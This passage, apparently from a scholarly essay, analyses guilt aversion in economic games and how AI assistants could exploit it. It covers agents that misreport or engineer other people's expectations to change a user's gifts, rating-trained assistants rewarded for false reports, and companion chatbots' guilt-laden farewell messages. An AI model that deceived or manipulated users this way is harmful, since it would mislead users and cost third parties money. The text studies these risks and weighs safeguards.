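The first premise is doubtful because people also pay when they think they owe the money. A passenger may tip because she believes the driver is entitled to what he expects, even though she would feel fine about leaving nothing. The formula gives her the same θ as someone who dreads feeling guilty. A defender could reply that she wants to do her duty and is better off when she does it. But if everything a person chooses makes her better off, nobody can knowingly sacrifice their own welfare for someone else, yet people seem to do this often.

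The second premise is true of some people, but we can't infer the size of the benefit from it. A passenger with 10 dollars and θ = 1.5 tips 3 to a driver who expects 3. By tipping, she avoids guilt worth 4.5. Because she never feels this guilt, her utility is 7, the money she has left. If we added the avoided guilt as a separate benefit, the total would be 11.5, and she would seem better off than with a driver who expected nothing, even though she could then have kept all 10 dollars without guilt. Avoiding guilt gives her a reason to tip once the driver expects it, but his expectation hasn't made her better off.

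It seems wrong, however, to ignore guilt that people actually feel. A passenger with θ = 0.5 who leaves the same driver nothing has a utility of 8.5, and the missing 1.5 could represent real distress. Choices alone can't show whether it does, so a researcher would also need to ask her how she felt. In the brain-scanning study described earlier, Chang and colleagues asked people how guilty they would have felt if they had returned a different amount. Such answers are imperfect, but they are about feelings, and θ may not be.

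One objection to the third premise is that some guilt comes from unreasonable demands. In the earlier example of a driver who expects the whole wallet, it would be odd to call the passenger's relief a benefit of the driver's greed. But an unreasonable demand can cause real distress, just as a phobia can. We have reason to discourage such demands, but not to ignore their effects.

A stronger objection is that when the passenger with θ = 0.5 leaves nothing, the formula includes her guilt about the driver's disappointment but not the disappointment itself. The two players' utilities add up to 8.5 if he expects 3 dollars and 10 if he expects nothing, though the money is the same, so teaching drivers to expect nothing looks like an improvement. With a passenger whose θ is 1.5, the driver would also lose his 3-dollar tip, and the total would stay at 10. A defender can fix this by counting the driver's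 disappointment and giving extra weight to poorer people, but these are further moral judgments that can't be derived from an estimate of θ.

The best case is for counting guilt as a loss of welfare when people feel it, but not counting avoided guilt as a separate benefit. An economist can still use θ, a person's sensitivity to guilt, to predict what people will do, even when it is a poor measure of how well off they are.

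## AI agents that tell people what others expect of them

An AI assistant with access to someone's email can tell him that a colleague hopes he will help with a presentation. It can draft his reply, and a personal agent can also write to the colleague and arrange the details. These messages may change what the colleague expects of him, or what he thinks she expects. If he is prone to guilt, the messages can change what he does even when his options and their material payoffs stay the same.

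Very few studies have directly tested AI agents that tell people what others expect of them. The closest experiments study related situations, such as chatbots that make guilt appeals on their own behalf, and they support conclusions about these agents only by analogy.

### What should the assistant report?

Suppose Sam has 10 dollars to divide with Lena, who expects to get 3 of them. His guilt sensitivity θ is 1.5. He learns what she expects only from his AI assistant, and he believes what it tells him. Like the taxi passenger, he gives whatever he thinks she expects. His felt utility counts only the guilt he feels, while the last column counts Lena's actual disappointment.

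| Expectation the assistant reports | Sam's gift | Sam's felt utility | Sam's utility given what Lena really expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that maximizes Sam's felt utility reports 0, because he then keeps everything and thinks he has disappointed nobody. An assistant that maximizes the value in the last column reports 3, the true number. One that maximizes Lena's payoff reports 10, or a lower number if Sam would resent such a high expectation.

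A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings may unintentionally reward false reports. If Sam rates the assistant right after dividing the money, his rating reflects his felt utility, which is highest after the false report of 0. He might give a lower rating a month later, because Lena may have told him by then that she was disappointed.

Giving equal weight to both people doesn't solve the problem, because Sam's felt utility and Lena's money add up to 10 in every row. If we use the last column for Sam instead, the total is 5.5 in the first row and 10 in the others. The assistant then has a reason not to understate Lena's expectation, but no reason not to exaggerate it.

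The effect of a report also depends on θ, which is hard to infer from behaviour. If Sam's θ were 0.5, he would give nothing, regardless of what he heard. Hearing the truth would lower his felt utility from 10 to 8.5 and bring Lena no money. Sam may still want to know that he is letting her down, even if it doesn't change his mind, though a kind assistant might be tempted to keep quiet.

All this assumes Sam believes the report. If he knew the assistant always said 0, he would ignore the report, just as a passenger ignores drivers who all claim to expect a big tip. But an assistant that has read Lena's messages and seems to have no stake in the outcome is more believable than Lena, so a false report from it could do more harm.

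### When the assistant creates the expectation

A personal agent that can write to Lena as well as to Sam doesn't have to lie to raise his gift:

1. It tells Lena that Sam will probably give her 6 dollars, and she believes it.
2. It tells Sam that Lena expects 6 dollars.
3. Sam gives 6 dollars.

The second statement is true when the agent makes it, and the first comes true because of the second. Sam ends up with a utility of 4 instead of 7. The agent had a basis for the forecast it gave Lena, since it knew what it was going to tell Sam and how he would react. With Sam's θ of 1.5, the agent could make any forecast up to 10 dollars come true this way.

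The agent did the harm earlier, when it wrote to Lena, so checking only its conversation with Sam would not reveal the problem. Once Lena expects 6, telling Sam the truth is the best thing the agent can do for him, because giving her 3 would be worth only 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 to him and giving nothing would be worth 10 − 9 = 1.

An agent that wants to help Sam can use the same method to lower Lena's expectation. If it tells her that Sam will probably give nothing, she expects nothing. The agent truthfully reports this to Sam, who then gives nothing, so Lena loses the 3 dollars she would otherwise have received. Sam's utility is 10, even if we calculate it from Lena's real expectation at the time of his choice. When the agent could only report expectations, it scored best on this measure by being honest, but now it can raise its score by lowering them.

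One solution is to judge the agent by what Lena expected before it wrote to her. Lowering her expectation then gives Sam a utility of 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, raising it to 6 gives him 4, and leaving it alone gives him 7. But some changes in expectations are reasonable. If Sam has lost his job, the agent should be able to tell Lena that he can't afford to give anything, without a penalty for lowering her expectation. And if an agent has been writing two people's messages for years, it is hard to say what they would have expected of each other without it.

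An agent may unintentionally raise expectations by writing warmer messages than its user would. *AI-Powered Promises*, an experiment from 2023, studied a trust game in which ChatGPT wrote messages that participants could rewrite. Promises were much more common than when people wrote their own messages, but recipients believed them less, and overall trust was about the same. People who made promises were more trustworthy, whether they or ChatGPT had written the promises.

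Those participants could edit a promise before sending it. A user who never sees his agent's promise is in a similar position to the dictators in Vanberg's experiment whose recipients had received a promise from someone else. These dictators shared less often than dictators who had made the promise themselves. By analogy, Sam may feel less bound by an expectation that his agent created than the guilt formula implies. An experimenter could test this by having agents promise the same amount with and without their users' approval.

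### Which rules would help?

A rule against false statements would protect Sam from the false reports in the first example, but not from an expectation that the agent created and then reported truthfully. The table compares this rule with four others.

| Rule for the agent | Lena expects 3, but it reports 6 | It guesses that Lena expects 6 | It raises her expectation to 6, then reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
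| Make no false statements | Prevents it | Prevents it only if the guess is wrong | Allows it |
| Report expectations only with evidence | Prevents it | Prevents it | Allows it |
| Disclose your own part in creating an expectation | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Allows it, but Sam knows |
| Don't raise expectations for leverage | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Prevents it if the motive is clear |
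| Tell others only what the user has approved about his plans | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Prevents it unless Sam approved the message |

The evidence rule is useful because people express hopes, expectations and demands in similar words. If Lena writes that 6 dollars would be wonderful, she hasn't said that she expects it. A guilt-prone Sam would give 6 if he thought she expected it but might give 3 if he knew she only hoped for it. An assistant that follows the rule would quote her message or say that it doesn't know what she expects. But the rule doesn't address expectations that the agent itself created. If Lena thanks the agent for the good news, her reply is excellent evidence that she now expects 6.

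Disclosure may help less than we would hope. Suppose the agent admits to Sam that Lena expects 6 only because of its message. She would be just as disappointed if he gave less, so with simple guilt he still gives 6. The admission helps him if he no longer considers the expectation legitimate, or if he has time to correct it. If he can write to Lena and bring her expectation back to 3 before he chooses, his utility returns to 7. The agent should therefore disclose its part before Sam decides, and preferably before Lena makes plans.

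*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in an AI agent's messages, and provides some evidence that people respond to disclosure. The disclosures significantly reduced how far participants' beliefs shifted, and lowered their average rating of the agent's intentions from 5.02 to 3.51. After everyone had learned about the agent's hidden incentive, participants who had seen the disclosures still gave its advice less credit than those who had not. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups, so a manipulative agent may also make people less willing to trust honest ones. However, the disclosures came from a separate interface, and an agent that manipulates its user may not disclose its own role truthfully.

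If Lena is told that the forecast of 6 dollars came from an agent and not from Sam, she may not rely on it, which might keep her from forming the expectation. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarizes research that found people trust a sender less when they learn that AI helped with a message, because they see it as a sign of low effort and insincerity. The same research suggests a drawback to disclosure, since Lena may also discount a message that Sam meant sincerely but asked the agent to write.

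The rule against leverage addresses the problem most directly but is the hardest to enforce. Agents often raise expectations for good reasons, such as when one confirms that Sam will send a report by Friday. An auditor would need to know whether the agent sent that message to coordinate work or to pressure Sam.

If the agent needs Sam's approval, an auditor can compare its messages with what he authorized and doesn't have to judge its motive. This rule would stop the agent from telling Lena to expect 6 unless Sam had agreed. He could still authorize it to tell her that he plans to give nothing, just as he could tell her himself. The main weakness is that people may approve drafts without reading them carefully, so the approval should cover the specific commitment and not just the message as a whole.

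The approval and evidence rules together seem the best starting point for an agent that works for one person. The approval rule limits what the agent can lead others to expect of its user, and the evidence rule limits what it can tell the user about those people. Neither rule covers an agent that works for Lena and truthfully tells Sam what she hopes for, but that is an ordinary request as long as Sam knows that the agent represents her.

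### How well do models know what people expect?

If Lena hasn't written anything about the money, the assistant may rely on what people usually consider appropriate. Language models are good at estimating this for everyday behaviour in the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares models' estimates with 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate behaviours are in different situations, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to the true averages than any participant's own ratings. Three later models, including GPT-5, did better than at least 96% of participants.

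The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average opinion while the participants gave their own. The models also made some large errors. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 estimated the appropriateness of reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43. The models' errors were correlated, so asking a second model is only a weak check on the first.

Models do much worse at comparing countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared the estimates of four models with surveys of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half on average. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. Asking in the local language helped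 only modestly.

Suppose, for example, that the customary tip is 1 dollar in one country and 7 in another. An assistant that reported figures halfway between each custom and the 4-dollar average would say 2.50 and 5.50. A guilt-prone traveller with θ = 1.5 would tip those amounts, giving 1.50 too much in the first country and 1.50 too little in the second, without knowing that she had disappointed the second driver.

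These studies measured what people find appropriate, which may differ from what a particular person expects. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) came closer to measuring expectations by studying predictions of repayment. In its trust game, player 1 sends up to 10 dollars, and player 2 receives three times that amount and decides how much to return. The researchers showed a model five past exchanges and asked what fraction the next player 2 would return. They used its answer to generate five new exchanges, showed it those, and repeated this 30 times. The starting data gradually lost their influence, so the later answers showed what the model tends to predict when it has little evidence.

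Among 20 models, GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to the behaviour of human players, who return 37.2% of what they receive on average. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. Because the money player 1 sends is tripled, he breaks even when 33.3% is returned. If he sends 10 dollars, he gets back about 11.16 on average at the human rate but only 9 at a rate of 30%. An assistant that underestimated repayment by a few percentage points would therefore advise a user who cares only about money to send nothing.

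A model's goal can matter as much as its predictions. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models play ten rounds as player 1 against a program that always returned the same fraction. When the program returned everything, o3-mini earned 96% of the maximum when told to be helpful, but only 40% when told to maximize profit, because it then hardly ever sent money. DeepSeek-R1, which experimented with small amounts first, earned 75% with the profit instruction. These models date from early 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones. In data from 2023 and early 2024, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, likewise found that instructions to play selfishly or unselfishly mattered more than which model was playing.

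A description of the other person can also change how a model treats them. In *Social Priors* (2026), models with antisocial training sent an average of $7.30 to an unspecified person after ten reciprocal exchanges, but $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. Models with prosocial training sent about $8.60 to both. If assistants' forecasts vary similarly, two people with the same record could get very different reputations.

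An assistant might also misjudge how people will feel. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), people attributed guilt to norm violators about 22% of the time. Closed-source models were fairly close, at 19% to 27%, but open-source models attributed guilt 28% to 32% of the time and overestimated onlookers' anger by up to 27%. An assistant with this bias might warn Sam that Lena will be furious when she would hardly mind.

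### Chatbots that ask people to stay

Some companion chatbots already appeal to guilt when users say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewell messages to each of six popular apps. Five of the apps, including Replika and Character.ai, responded manipulatively 37.4% of the time. About a third of these responses suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Flourish, a wellness app, never responded manipulatively, so companies can avoid the practice.

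In an experiment, 1,161 people each chatted with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They could leave at once or keep chatting. The table shows how they reacted to four of the bot's six possible replies.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
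| A plea not to leave, because it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The guilt appeals in the middle rows kept people in the conversation, but apparently not by making them feel guilty. Participants rated their guilt, anger, curiosity and enjoyment, and De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt explained why people stayed. Anger explained some of the extra messages, and curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Many people also replied out of politeness while repeating that they wanted to leave.

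The experiment is therefore weak evidence for guilt aversion in this setting. Jessie's messages were about the chatbot's own supposed needs after a short conversation with a stranger. Sam's assistant, however, tells him about the expectations of a real person, whom he may have known for years, so guilt might matter more in his case.

Such appeals can also backfire. In a separate experiment, people who read the plea not to leave rated their intention to stop using the app at 70 out of 100, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. The hint kept people chatting the longest but caused no such backlash, so a company can't rely on complaints to find every manipulative message.

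### Do people feel guilty towards machines?

People may feel less guilt when they deal with another person through an agent. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared Japanese and American participants who played a trust minigame and a prisoner's dilemma with either a human or an AI partner. In the trust minigame, the safe option gave each player 30 points, sharing gave each player 70, and grabbing gave 100 to player 2 and nothing to player 1.

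| Country | Player 2 shared with a human | Player 2 shared with an AI | Average guilt after exploiting an AI, from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% | 0.7 |
| Japan | 66% | 56% | 2.5 |

Americans who exploited a human in either game reported an average guilt of 1.5, about twice as much as those who exploited an AI. Japanese participants reported similar guilt in both cases. The link between guilt and sharing is only a correlation. The guilt figures also exclude everyone who cooperated, including the people who would have felt worst about exploiting their partner.

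The results also don't show why Americans cared less. They may have had a lower θ towards machines, or they may have thought that a machine has no expectations to disappoint. Also, nobody received the money that the AI earned, whereas a personal agent usually acts for someone who loses money when another player exploits the agent.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 3,552 people using games where the outcome did affect another person. Participants became less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative when ChatGPT made that person's decisions. So people may not behave as they ordinarily would with a human partner, even when a human stands to benefit. An agent negotiating for Sam might do better by reminding the other side what he is counting on, which gives it another reason to make claims about his expectations.

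People don't seem to hold someone to a lower standard when an AI agent decides for them. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge decisions in dictator and ultimatum games. Participants rated dictators' offers as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf, and found it more acceptable to reject a model's offer in the ultimatum game. But they did not object more when a model rejected an offer.

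### One adviser for millions of people

A system that advises millions of people, rather than only Sam, can influence how much people customarily give. If every giver has θ = 1.5 and everyone believes the system, then whenever it announces an amount up to 10 dollars, recipients expect that amount and givers give it. A company that scored the system only on accuracy would give it a perfect score whichever of these amounts it announced.

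In the trust minigame with the original payoffs, a small difference in the first report could have a large effect. If everyone in player 2's role has θ = 0.5, they share only if they think player 1 put the chance of sharing above 80%. If the system first announces that 85% of people share, player 1 trusts player 2, who shares, and the system can raise its figure to 100%. If it announces 70% instead, player 1 still trusts player 2, but she grabs, and the next figure is 0%. Nobody trusts after that, so the system gets no new data that could correct that figure. From then on each player gets 5, instead of the 10 they would get if the first figure were 85%.

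Errors about norms could become true in the same way. In the tipping example, the assistant reported tips of 2.50 and 5.50 dollars in countries where people tipped 1 and 7 dollars. If drivers and passengers both relied on it, tips would move towards the reported amounts, and a later survey would make the assistant look accurate. The theory predicts this, but no experiment has shown it.

The nearest evidence is about how models use information about a community. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, asked three open-weight models to advise a user in a "snowdrift" game. Each player gets $2.25 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets $1.50 and the other gets $3. A player who cares only about money should therefore do the opposite of what the other player does. The prompt also gave the percentage of the wider community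 who believed cooperating was good.

When the prompt didn't explain why this percentage mattered, the models generally recommended less cooperation as it rose, in effect advising users to take advantage of other people's goodwill. They generally recommended more cooperation as the percentage rose if the prompt said that the user also cared about conforming and being consistent. If everyone relied on such a model, a few lines in the prompt could determine whether a report of widespread support for cooperation increased or reduced cooperation.

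The models sometimes had to choose a belief for the user to express publicly as well as an action. In a prisoner's dilemma, they consistently recommended some cooperation only when they didn't have to choose a public belief and the prompt mentioned conformity. When they did have to choose one, they had the user publicly endorse cooperation more often as community support for it rose, but still advised the user to defect. Klingborg and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated the public statement alone as a way to conform. If many people followed this advice, they would lead each other to expect cooperation and then defect.

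In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) subtracted a guilt term like Battigalli and Dufwenberg's from each learning agent's reward in a "stag hunt". In one version, two agents get 40 each if both hunt the stag and 20 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, it gets 0 and the other gets 30. Guilt-averse agents that also updated their second-order beliefs learned to cooperate more often than those that didn't.

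Nguyen and colleagues show that enough guilt can leave the stag hunt as the only equilibrium, but they hold fixed what each agent thinks the other expects. Suppose agent 1 thinks that agent 2 expects a payoff of 25. If agent 2 hunts hares, agent 1 gets 20 − 5θ from hunting hares too and 0 from hunting the stag, so agent 1 prefers the stag if θ is above 4. But if both expect hares, hunting them disappoints nobody, so the bad equilibrium survives, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. Guilt helps only if something raises expectations first, as a widely trusted adviser could.

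When several reports would each come true if people believed them, the AI adviser needs a reason other than accuracy to choose one. It could report what people expected before it began advising them. This would avoid imposing a new custom, but it would also preserve any bad custom that already exists, such as everyone refusing to trust. The case for changing expectations is strongest in games like the trust minigame and the stag hunt, where everyone gains from the better equilibrium. It is much weaker for gifts and tips, where a higher expectation only moves money from one person to another.
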